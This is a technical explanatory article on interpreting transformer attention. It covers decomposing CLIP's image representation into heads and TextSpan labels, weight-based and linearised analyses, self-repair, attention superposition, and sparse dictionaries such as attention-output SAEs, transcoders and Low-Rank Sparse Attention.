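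The MLP term is also the hardest to split further, because an MLP's non-linear function mixes everything that enters it. Mickus and colleagues fitted the best linear map from each MLP's input to its output on almost 900,000 tokens, and these maps left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained. The terms also affect one another through the scaling factors, which depend on the size of earlier vectors.

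### CLIP's image representation

A split into heads is easier to use if there is a way to interpret each head's vector. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, provides a way to do this. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image without further training (zero-shot), a user encodes phrases such as "an image of a Chihuahua" and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector.

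Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, realised that the parts of an image's vector can be compared with text in the same way. CLIP's vision transformer reads its output from one extra token, the class token, and a matrix $P$ projects this output into the space shared with text. Since $P$ is linear, it applies to each term of the sum separately. The attention part of the representation becomes

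$$\sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = a_i^{l,h}\, x_i^{l}\, W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h} P ,$$

where $a_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $i$ when the class token attends, and $x_i^l$ is that token's vector after normalisation. Adding up the terms over $i$ gives one vector per head, and adding them over $l$ and $h$ gives one vector per image patch. Every such vector can be compared with any sentence.

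Many CLIP models apply a final normalisation before $P$. Gandelsman and colleagues record its mean and standard deviation, absorb the division into $P$, and split the remaining shift equally among the attention terms. The equal split is a convention. Centring each term separately would have given slightly different contributions with the same exact total.

They then used mean-ablation to measure which terms affect classification. Mean-ablation replaces a term with its average over a dataset, which removes the term's information about a particular image. They took the averages over ImageNet's validation set and replaced only the direct terms, leaving the rest of the run unchanged. Replacing every MLP term lowered ImageNet accuracy by one to three points. Replacing the attention terms from all layers except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those from the last four as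 well reduced accuracy drastically.

The MLPs' small effect here may be consistent with their large share in BERT, because the two studies measured different things in different models. A term can make up much of a vector's length and still hardly affect which caption is closest. The CLIP test also leaves out what the MLPs contribute by changing the inputs of later heads.

### How TextSpan labels a head

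In ViT-L, the model Gandelsman and colleagues studied most closely, the last four layers contain 64 heads. Their algorithm TextSpan looks for a short list of sentences whose directions account for most of the variation in one head's output. It works greedily:

1. Collect the head's output vectors for many images, and encode a large pool of candidate sentences with CLIP's text encoder. Project the sentence vectors onto the space that the head's outputs span.
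2. For each sentence, take the dot product of its vector with every head output, and compute the variance of these numbers across images.
3. Add the sentence with the highest variance to the list.
4. Remove that sentence's direction from all head outputs and all remaining sentence vectors, then return to step 2 until the list has $m$ sentences.

The fourth step keeps the list from filling up with near-synonyms. The projection in the first step shortens any sentence vector that lies mostly outside the head's output space, so those sentences score low.

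ChatGPT wrote the 3,498 descriptions in the pool. For some heads, the top descriptions obviously share a theme. One head's list starts with "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", while other heads' lists contain colours, numbers of objects, letters, or places such as Seoul and the Arizona desert. The pool partly depended on these findings, because Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more colours and letters after seeing the first results.

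To check the labels, they replaced each head's output with its projection onto its chosen sentences and replaced all other terms with their averages. With 60 sentences per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the full model. This small drop is weak evidence for the labels, because each head in ViT-L can write to only 64 dimensions, and almost any 60 independent directions within them would preserve most of its output. It is better evidence that the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than both common English words and random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

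### Removing a cue and finding objects

If some heads mostly carry information about location, removing them should help a classifier that relies too much on backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Models often misclassify a waterbird on land. The researchers read the TextSpan lists, marked the heads associated with geography or image location, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of those heads. As a control, they ablated ten random heads and kept the best of five trials. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. The worst group is the combination of bird and background for which the model has the lowest accuracy.

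| CLIP model | ImageNet, full model | ImageNet, MLP terms averaged | Waterbirds worst group, full model | Best random ablation | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

ViT-L's gain of 25 points is well above the control, so the labels capture something these heads contribute. The gains in the other two models are much smaller. A person also had to know in advance that the background was misleading.

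Grouping the same terms by patch can locate objects in an image. Gandelsman and colleagues take the dot product of each patch's total contribution with the text vector for the image's class, then apply a threshold to separate the object from the background. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, this classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for Grad-CAM, the best competing method, and 65.7% for the raw attention weights. Maps for individual heads can be more specific. For one photograph, a geolocation head's strongest description was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the contributing patches covered the Eiffel Tower.

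These maps depend on the late layers keeping information roughly where it was in the image. The vector $x_i^l$ belongs to position $i$, but by layer 21 it also contains information from other patches. The segmentation results suggest that enough information stays local for the maps to work, at least for whole objects.

The 2023 study requires a vision transformer, a representation space shared with text, and a set of images to run through the model. Later studies have dropped each of these requirements in turn, and others have applied the original decomposition to social bias and to attacks that fool CLIP with written words.

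### Vision transformers without a text encoder

Models such as DINOv2 have no text encoder, and some vision transformers merge patches or restrict attention to windows, which makes the representation harder to write as a sum. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) addresses both problems. Its function RepDecompose starts at the final representation and traces the recorded computation backwards, splitting each linear step into its summands and stopping at non-linear ones. It returns the direct contribution of each head and MLP, so nobody has to derive the decomposition by hand.

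Interpreting these contributions does require training. A second procedure, CompAlign, learns one linear map per component so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. The maps should not make a component's weak features look strong. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that if the maps preserve the order of vector lengths within and across components, each map must be a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling. The training loss therefore penalises maps that depart from this form.

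They tested CompAlign on DeiT, an ImageNet classifier whose own output layer provides a separate set of labels. On average, 18.5% of the ten descriptions CompAlign gave a component exactly matched the ten from DeiT's output layer, compared with 8% when all components shared a single map. About 1% would match if the ten were chosen at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CompAlign's labels therefore contain real information, but most of them differ from DeiT's own.

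The models also build their representations in different layers. Averaging out the last few layers brought ImageNet accuracy to zero in CLIP and DINOv2. Models trained on ImageNet reached zero only after more than half their layers were averaged out, which suggests that many of those layers contribute the same useful information.

### Neuron-head pairs in ResNet-based CLIP

Some CLIP models use a ResNet, a convolutional network, instead of a vision transformer. A ResNet applies a ReLU after each residual addition, so its layers do not simply add up. But CLIP's version ends in a single attention layer that pools the image into one vector, and that step can still be split. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, divide it by head and by the neurons that feed it. The contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ is

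$$r^{n,h} = \Big(\sum_i a_i^h z_{i,n}\Big)\, w^{n,h},$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ and $w^{n,h}$ is row $n$ of the head's OV matrix.

Bu and Gandelsman report that a single direction can replace each pair's contribution without changing ImageNet accuracy (70.7%). This follows from the formula, because the bracket is a single number and $w^{n,h}$ is the same for every image. Their comparison with whole neurons is more informative. Summed over all heads, a neuron's contribution spans several directions, and keeping only the main one lowers accuracy to 66.9%.

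They also found that a fairly small set of pairs accounts for most of the accuracy, since averaging out the bottom 80% lowered it by about 5%. Some pairs responded to narrower subjects than their neurons did. For example, one neuron responded most strongly to butterflies in general, while its pair with head 21 responded most strongly to clothing with butterflies on it. Dividing the sum more finely reduced the mixing of unrelated subjects, but the top images for many pairs still contained it.

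### Reading heads from their weights

TextSpan's labels depend on which images it sees. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid images altogether by analysing the weights. Their method, SITH, applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the value-output matrix of each head, which is the product $W_VW_O$. SVD rewrites the matrix so that a head's output becomes

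$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_j a_{ij} \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_j\cdot u_k)\,v_k .$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction the head reads, $v_k$ is the direction it writes in response, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the link. The reading directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the writing directions. If the strengths all differ, the decomposition is unique except for signs. SVD avoids the ambiguity of the hexagon, but only by assuming orthogonality. If a head handles more than 64 features, the 64 pairs also can't give each feature its own direction.

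SITH names a writing direction by projecting it into CLIP's shared space and approximating it with a few terms from ConceptNet, a large vocabulary of everyday concepts. The algorithm adds one term at a time, with non-negative coefficients, and favours terms that both reduce the remaining error and resemble those already chosen. Even 50 terms did not fully reconstruct every direction. One direction in layer 23 was described as "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and one in layer 22 as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Because the algorithm favours similar terms, a coherent list isn't evidence that the direction itself is coherent. Gentile and colleagues therefore also retrieved the images closest to each direction, and a vision-language model rated them a good match for the descriptions, especially in the last layer.

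On Waterbirds, setting the strength of background-related directions to zero raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. Zeroing whole heads chosen with TextSpan gave 68.0%, but Gandelsman and colleagues had reached 72.9% with mean-ablation, so the advantage of finer edits is not yet clear. Other edits had little effect. Amplifying task-related directions raised accuracy on three datasets by 0.3 to 1.0 points. An edit against unsafe content raised the rate at which text queries for unsafe images retrieved the matching safe image from 29.3% to 29.5%, while a model trained for this purpose reached 46.3%.

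SITH may be more useful for comparing versions of a model. When Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets or birds, the heads' writing directions barely changed. When they analysed the difference between the old and new weights in the same way, they mostly got terms from the new subject, such as "alpine flowers" or "english bulldog".

### A whole transformer as a linear map

All these methods stop at the non-linear steps. It is possible to go further by freezing those steps too. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, write every operation as a matrix that depends on the input. Recorded attention weights and normalisation factors become constants, as before. For an MLP neuron with input $z$ and activation function $\phi$, the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ also becomes a constant, so that multiplying $z$ by it returns the recorded activation. The whole network is then a product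 of matrices, and for one input each final vector is

$$x_i^L = \sum_j x_j^0\, T_{ij},$$

leaving out biases. There is one matrix $T_{ij}$ for every pair of output and input tokens. Unlike the direct contributions in CLIP, these matrices include every path through intermediate layers.

The full set of matrices is also very large. For BERT-base and a text of 128 tokens, it has about 9.7 billion entries, which apply only to that text. Atad and colleagues therefore reduce each matrix to one number that measures how much token $j$ matters to token $i$. They tested these scores by masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the final representation moved. In DeiT-Base, their best score for this effect was above 0.82, while eight ways of combining attention weights all stayed below 0.6. The pattern was the same in BERT, but results were less clear for models that generate text.

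Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, obtained similar matrices for language models with up to 14 billion parameters. He differentiated the output with respect to the input embeddings while treating the frozen quantities as constants. These matrices, which he calls the detached Jacobian, reproduced the predicted output vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. The ordinary derivative did not reproduce it.

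Golden then applied SVD to each token's matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest writing directions decoded to plausible next words, including "most" and "first". The reading directions decoded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to it. In Qwen 3 14B, the directions did not become intelligible until around layer 25, where they decoded to words such as "highway" and "exit". The predicted word, "only", became prominent later.

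Most matrices were dominated by very few directions. Golden measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared, which equals 1 when there is only a single direction. Over 100 short phrases, it averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. In pilot tests with one example per model, he also used matrices computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to steer three models towards the bridge in unrelated sentences.

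The tiny reconstruction error is weak evidence that a matrix describes how the model works. In Llama 3.2 3B, a single token's matrix has over 9 million entries, but matching the output vector imposes only 3,072 conditions. Many matrices therefore give the same output, and the choice of what to freeze determines which one is used. For example, the function $x_1x_2$ equals 6 at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. Freezing $x_2$ gives the linear map $3x_1$, which attributes the whole result to $x_1$, while freezing $x_1$ gives $2x_2$, which attributes it all to $x_2$. Both maps give exactly 6. Attention similarly multiplies weights by values, so freezing the weights attributes the result to the values and none of it to the queries and keys that determine the weights.

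The maps also fail away from the input, and Golden notes that the detached Jacobian is already very different a short distance away. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error for nearby inputs, but the bound follows from the triangle inequality for any linear map that is exact at the starting point, even a badly chosen one. They got more encouraging results on factual relations, where they averaged the matrices from three examples of a relation, such as which workplace goes with which job, and applied the average to new cases. On most relations, the averaged matrix agreed with Pythia-1B more often than a method based on ordinary derivatives did, but on some, such as the typical age for an occupation, it did no better than chance.

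### Direct effects and self-repair

Gandelsman and colleagues, like Balasubramanian and colleagues, count only what a component adds directly to the output. An early head may add almost nothing directly but still supply information that a later head depends on. Both groups acknowledge this and leave indirect effects to future work.

In a language model, a head's direct effect can be compared with its full effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the direct effect as the amount the head's output adds to the logit (the score before the softmax) of the correct next token. To measure the full effect, they replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text and rerun the rest of the model. If later components did not react, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later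 components have compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had seen this repair when they ablated whole attention layers on factual questions. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the backups. Rushing and Nanda found it for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

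Some of the repair comes from the last normalisation, which decompositions treat as a constant. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the other contributions grow. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ for the change in the head's direct effect,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

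Suppose the logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by 2%, so that $S/S'$ is about 1.02. The logit then falls by about 0.27 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for around 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of earlier components' output, and cancel less when that output is missing.

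The CLIP ablations avoid this problem because they edit only the final sum, leaving the outputs of later layers unchanged. They therefore isolate direct contributions but poorly predict the effect of deleting a head. SITH edits the weights, so later layers receive the altered vectors.

### Heads with several roles

Even if we knew a head's effects exactly, we would not necessarily know what it represents. TextSpan's top five descriptions for one head in layer 21 of ViT-L are of dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and ancient castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool of candidate descriptions may lack the right one, or that the head may only make sense together with others. The last possibility resembles attention superposition, the idea that features are spread across heads.

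Balasubramanian and colleagues found support for it in other vision transformers. Many components encoded the same feature. In the larger models, Swin and MaxViT, individual components responded only weakly to features that groups of them captured well. They concluded that fixed labels were unsuitable and instead scored every component for every feature. For image retrieval, they added up the contributions of several high-scoring components.

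## How are interpretable features extracted from attention outputs?

Mixed TextSpan lists, like the one with dogs, a bridge and the letter R, suggest a whole head may be the wrong unit to describe. Several research groups therefore train sparse dictionaries on the output of an entire attention layer, so a feature can correspond to part of one head or to parts of several. Most of the resulting features are interpretable, and attention weights link them to particular source tokens. It is harder to establish whether they match the units the model uses.

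### Shared heads and divided functions

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that an attention layer performs more functions than it has heads. If it is right, one head can serve several unrelated functions, and one function can depend on several heads.

There is good evidence that individual heads serve several functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with three behaviours. It attends from the last three digits of a year to the "1" that the tokenizer has split off, from the second part of a long word to the first ("ability" to "interpret"), and from one line break to the previous one. An earlier project had studied only the line-break behaviour, which the model uses to work out line width. When Luger and colleagues applied PCA to the head's queries, keys and outputs, each set fell into clusters that matched the three behaviours.

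An attention head with several unrelated functions doesn't have to involve superposition. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write each function in a separate direction, and later components can separate them by reading this head alone. An MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has several meanings, later components can separate them only by reading other neurons too.

It is less certain that one function can be spread across several heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a small two-head model in which the first head writes a prediction and the second cancels it if the source token is the wrong one. The correct rule appears only when the two outputs are added. Luger and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in large language models, but as of May 2026 they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They are looking for a behaviour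 that is hard to interpret in any single head and clear only when several are considered together.

### Sparse autoencoders on head outputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs without assuming that heads are the right units. Each head $h$ computes a weighted average of value vectors, $z_h$. They concatenated these averages into one vector $(z_1,\dots,z_H)$ and trained an ordinary SAE to reconstruct it. Each head keeps its own block of coordinates in this vector, because the output matrix has not yet mixed the heads' outputs.

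Every feature's decoder vector also splits into one block per head. The length of a block, divided by the total length of all blocks, estimates how much that head writes the feature in general. For a single prompt, the encoder gives a more specific answer. If $w_h$ is the encoder's block for head $h$, the feature's value before the ReLU is

$$\sum_h w_h\cdot z_h = \sum_h\sum_j a^h_{ij}\,(w_h\cdot v^h_j),$$

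leaving out biases. Here $a^h_{ij}$ is the recorded attention weight from position $i$ to token $j$, and $v^h_j$ is that token's value vector. Each term gives the contribution of one source token through one head. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution.

If both output matrices in the two-head example leave the values unchanged, the SAE receives (0.3, 0.2, −0.1, −0.1) instead of the sum (0.2, 0.1), so it can detect that head B subtracted something. A feature with the encoder vector (1, 0, −1, 0) has the value 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Head A contributes 0.3 and head B contributes 0.1, both from the second token.

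With the attention weights and normalisation factors frozen, the same calculation can continue backwards through earlier attention layers, but not through MLPs.

Most of the SAEs were for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Depending on the layer, between 3 and 21 features were active per token on average. When Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's original outputs with the reconstructions, the model kept 76% to 99% of the benefit that the layer provides over an output of zeros. They judged 80% of features interpretable, but inspected only 30 per layer. For a sample of 30, an estimate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 92%. Results were somewhat worse for one layer of the larger Gemma 2B, with 90 features active per token, 75% of the benefit preserved and 66% of features judged interpretable.

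Some features track context, such as whether a token is inside a question or in a text about pets. Others perform induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. For example, one feature is active on "black" if "blackboard" appeared earlier, and predicts "board". Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a particular next token.

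They also inspected the ten features most strongly associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of heads have at least two functions. The estimate depends on a person's judgement of which features are related, and on the SAE having learned suitable features, so they checked one head in layer 10 without using the SAE. Its features had suggested two functions, copying digits from earlier in the text and completing web addresses. Removing this head increased the model's loss on both tasks more than removing any other head in the layer.

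The features also helped distinguish two heads in layer 5 that both perform induction. Head 5.1's features responded mainly when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, while head 5.5's needed only one. To confirm this, the researchers replaced a token in real examples of longer matches so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

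If a sentence mentions "John and Mary" and then breaks off just as John is about to give something to someone, GPT-2 Small continues it with "Mary", the name that has not been repeated. Earlier work had found that some attention heads carry a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified what it encoded. Kissane and colleagues inferred from three SAE features that the signal probably encodes whether the name came before or after "and". They tested this by replacing the outputs of the relevant attention layers with outputs from altered sentences. When they changed the names and all the distances but kept the name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its preference for the correct name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

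These tests are good evidence that attention-output SAEs lead to correct hypotheses about a model. But the SAE isn't given the source tokens during training, and attribution traces them only afterwards. A feature may also get its value from different heads on different prompts.

### Features with their own attention patterns

A multitoken transcoder includes the movement between tokens in training. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe the method in an informal research update, which they ask readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The transcoder has three parts:

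- An encoder, applied to each source token, computes feature activations from the residual stream entering the layer.
- Each feature has learned coefficients $c_h$ that combine the model's recorded attention patterns $A^h$ into one pattern, $\sum_h c_hA^h$. This pattern moves the feature's activations to later positions.
- A decoder at the destination writes each feature's direction, scaled by the amount that arrived.

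Training minimises the error in predicting either the attention layer's output or the residual stream after the whole layer, plus a penalty on encoder activity. To predict the residual stream, the transcoder must also imitate the MLP, so it needs an extra pattern that leaves each activation where it is.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Induction features relied mostly on heads already known to perform induction. Another feature attended to surprising tokens, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

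To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head. The transcoder then usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. They count this as moderate evidence for superposition. However, a feature that can combine several patterns is more flexible, so it might fit better even if each real function belonged to a single head.

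There are also signs that functions extend over several layers. An SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. But this would also happen if the two layers contained much of the same information about each token.

Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether it helps to learn features and their movement together. For comparison, they trained an encoder only to reconstruct activations, as in an SAE, and then trained a second decoder to predict attention from the resulting features. These features were substantially harder to interpret than the transcoder's, and their predictions were comparable or worse except when very few features were active. The results support including attention during training, but they come from one preliminary study.

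### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

Multitoken transcoders inherit the model's attention patterns, so they can't show how those patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried a more ambitious method, an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original layer and is trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A penalty keeps each head simple so that, ideally, it performs one function.

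The penalty for one head is

$$\big[\|W_{QK}\|_*\,\|W_{OV}\|_*\big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The limits on $\beta$ determine when functions should share a head. Suppose that a layer implements four independent skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". Each needs one singular value of 1 in its QK matrix and one in its OV matrix. With $\beta = 0.75$, putting all four in one head costs $(4\cdot4)^{0.75}=8$, while four separate heads cost only 4. The penalty therefore favours separating them, as it would for any $\beta$ above ½.

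Induction is different because the same matching rule can be used to copy many kinds of information. If induction needs four dimensions in QK and four in OV, a single head again has a penalty of 8. Splitting the OV part into four heads would repeat the matching rule in each and raise the total penalty to $4\cdot 4^{0.75}\approx 11.3$. The penalty keeps induction in one head as long as $\beta$ is below 1.

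The trained layers contained heads for particular skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think the most likely reason was poor optimisation. Large numbers of heads were hard to train efficiently, there were many possible loss functions and settings, and they had no clear measure of which version was better. They concluded that the approach would probably work but would not be easy, and moved on to simpler experiments.

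### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) is also a wide attention layer that imitates the original, but most of its simplicity comes from its architecture. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, and a later version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026.

A Lorsa head has a reading vector $w_v$ and a writing vector $w_o$ in place of full value and output matrices. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the documentation from the group that developed the method, gives the calculation for a whole text. At position $i$, head $h$ has the activation

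$$z_i^h = \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,(x_j\cdot w_v^h).$$

The attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ come from queries, keys and a softmax in the usual way. The layer then keeps the $K$ heads with the largest activations at that position and adds their outputs:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{Top}K(i)} z_i^h\, w_o^h .$$

Training minimises the mean squared error between $\hat y_i$ and the original attention layer's output. The loss has no separate sparsity penalty because $K$ fixes the number of active heads.

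Ideally, each head would also have a one-dimensional query and key. But He et al. found that performance dropped sharply when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original model, so they kept the original size and had groups of heads share the same query and key matrices. Performance also fell when there were fewer distinct query-key pairs than original heads. In Pythia-160M, queries and keys have 64 dimensions and each group has 64 heads. If the model's width is $d$, each group's query and key matrices have $2\cdot64\,d$ parameters in total, or $2d$ per head. Each head's reading and writing vectors add another $2d$, for a total of $4d$, the same as if the head had its own one-dimensional query and key.

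He et al. trained a Lorsa layer for every attention layer of Pythia-160M and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 800 million tokens for each model.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Distinct query-key pairs in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
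| Parameters, Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

### From a source token to a target token

One Lorsa head in layer 5 of Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". Its queries respond mainly to the current token, and its keys to a "you" together with the token before it. In "I thank you and thank", the second "thank" matches the "you" because that "you" follows the first "thank".

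Suppose the attention weights over the five tokens are 0.02, 0.03, 0.90, 0.03 and 0.02, with the 0.90 on "you". The reading vector responds to features for "you" and "your", so let $x_j\cdot w_v$ be 4 at "you" and 0 elsewhere. The activation at the last token is then 0.90 · 4 = 3.6. If this is among the $K$ largest activations, the head adds 3.6 times its writing vector to the output, which makes "you" more likely as the next word. If the earlier phrase had been "thank him", $x_j\cdot w_v$ would have been close to 0 at every token, and the head would have stayed inactive even if it had attended to "him".

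The activation is a sum over source tokens, so each token's share is easy to see. Here the whole 3.6 comes from "you". These shares are like the source attributions for SAE features, except that an SAE feature may combine contributions through several attention patterns, while a Lorsa head has only one.

This function seems to be spread across more than one original head. He and colleagues estimate that the Lorsa head corresponds almost equally to Pythia's heads 5.0 and 5.7. But both heads perform induction on their own, so the Lorsa head isn't the kind of example Luger and colleagues are looking for.

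Across all Lorsa heads in Pythia, about half came mainly from a single original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. He and colleagues counted the fewest original heads that together explained over 90% of a Lorsa head's output. Their main text gives a lower figure of about 25% for Lorsa heads spread across several original heads. Either figure is only indirect evidence of superposition, because training may have merged similar functions that the model performs separately.

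### What the Lorsa heads do

He et al. looked for Lorsa heads with particular functions by removing each head's output and measuring the effect on the model's prediction. Many of the heads they found are narrower versions of known types of ordinary attention heads.

| Type | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Induction | Predicts what followed an earlier match, with separate heads for "you", for last names and for abbreviations |
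| Successor | Attends to the previous number and predicts the next one |
| Acronym | Attends to a parenthesis and the text before it to predict an abbreviation |
| Copy suppression | Attends to an earlier subject and makes its repetition less likely |
| Attention sink | Attends to the marker at the start of the text |
| Thematic anchor | Attends from all later tokens to words on one topic, such as the presidency |

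In the ICLR version, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report subtoken induction heads, which match characters instead of whole tokens. These could be useful when a tokenizer encodes a name as one token in one place but splits it in another, since ordinary induction would then find no matching token.

Several simple heads can combine, as the arithmetic heads in Llama 3.1 8B do. For the prompt "36+62=", three of them retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. The second number must end in 2, lie between 55 and 99, and lie between 38 and 63, which leaves only 62.

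### How Lorsa compares with SAEs

He et al. used GPT-4o to test interpretability automatically. GPT-4o read the eight texts on which a Lorsa head or SAE feature was most active, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict activity in four other texts with high activity and four random ones. A second test did the same for the contributions of source tokens. Running both tests on 100 heads and 100 features per layer of Pythia-160M gave 24 comparisons. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and SAEs in 3, while the other 15 showed no significant difference. One or two significant results would be expected by chance, so the two methods are about equally interpretable on these tests. Both scored lower in deeper layers.

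SAEs reconstruct attention outputs more accurately than Lorsa, but their task is easier because an SAE receives the vector it has to rebuild, whereas Lorsa has to compute it from the layer's inputs. The two methods also tend to have large errors on the same tokens, possibly because some of the attention output is too rare, too dense or too non-linear for any sparse dictionary of this kind to capture.

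He and colleagues claim that Lorsa is better for tracing how a model computes something. Its structure partly supports this claim, since a Lorsa head specifies both what information moves and which queries and keys cause it to move. The evidence in the 2025 version is mainly examples, including an induction circuit in a two-layer model where Lorsa and transcoders replaced all the attention and MLP layers. Heads that share queries and keys may also be hard to understand separately.

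A Lorsa head's attention pattern need not be one that the model uses. Lorsa learns its own patterns, and its training loss depends only on the accuracy of its output, which two layers can nearly share while attending to different tokens. When He and colleagues made Lorsa keep the original query and key weights, the unexplained variance rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. They conclude that Lorsa learns patterns the original weights don't contain. But the increase is small, and it might be worth accepting to get attention patterns that are known to be the model's own.

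All these methods also assume that each feature writes in one direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this assumption splits a function such as induction into many features, although it might be easier to understand as one. That would explain why Kissane and colleagues' SAEs have hundreds of induction features and why Lorsa has separate heads for "you" and last names. It is unclear how many directions a natural unit would need. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features by their attention patterns, the groups varied smoothly in size, with no clear division between one-directional and many-directional functions.

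### Why so many dictionary entries stay unused

Both attention-output SAEs and Lorsa layers can waste much of their capacity. He and colleagues found that most entries in each were never active, even after searching for better training settings. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) links the problem to the geometry of the data.

They measured how many dimensions attention outputs really use. For a set of centred activations with singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_r$, let $p_k$ be $\sigma_k$ divided by the sum of all the singular values. The effective rank is

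$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and GPT-2, the effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The "collapse" is relative, since 60% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B is still about 2,500.

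Text prediction seems to depend on fewer than half of the attention output's dimensions. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest directions of the attention output and measured how well the model still predicted text. Keeping 39.1% of the dimensions preserved over 99% of the layer's benefit. Preserving that much required 95.3% of the dimensions for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

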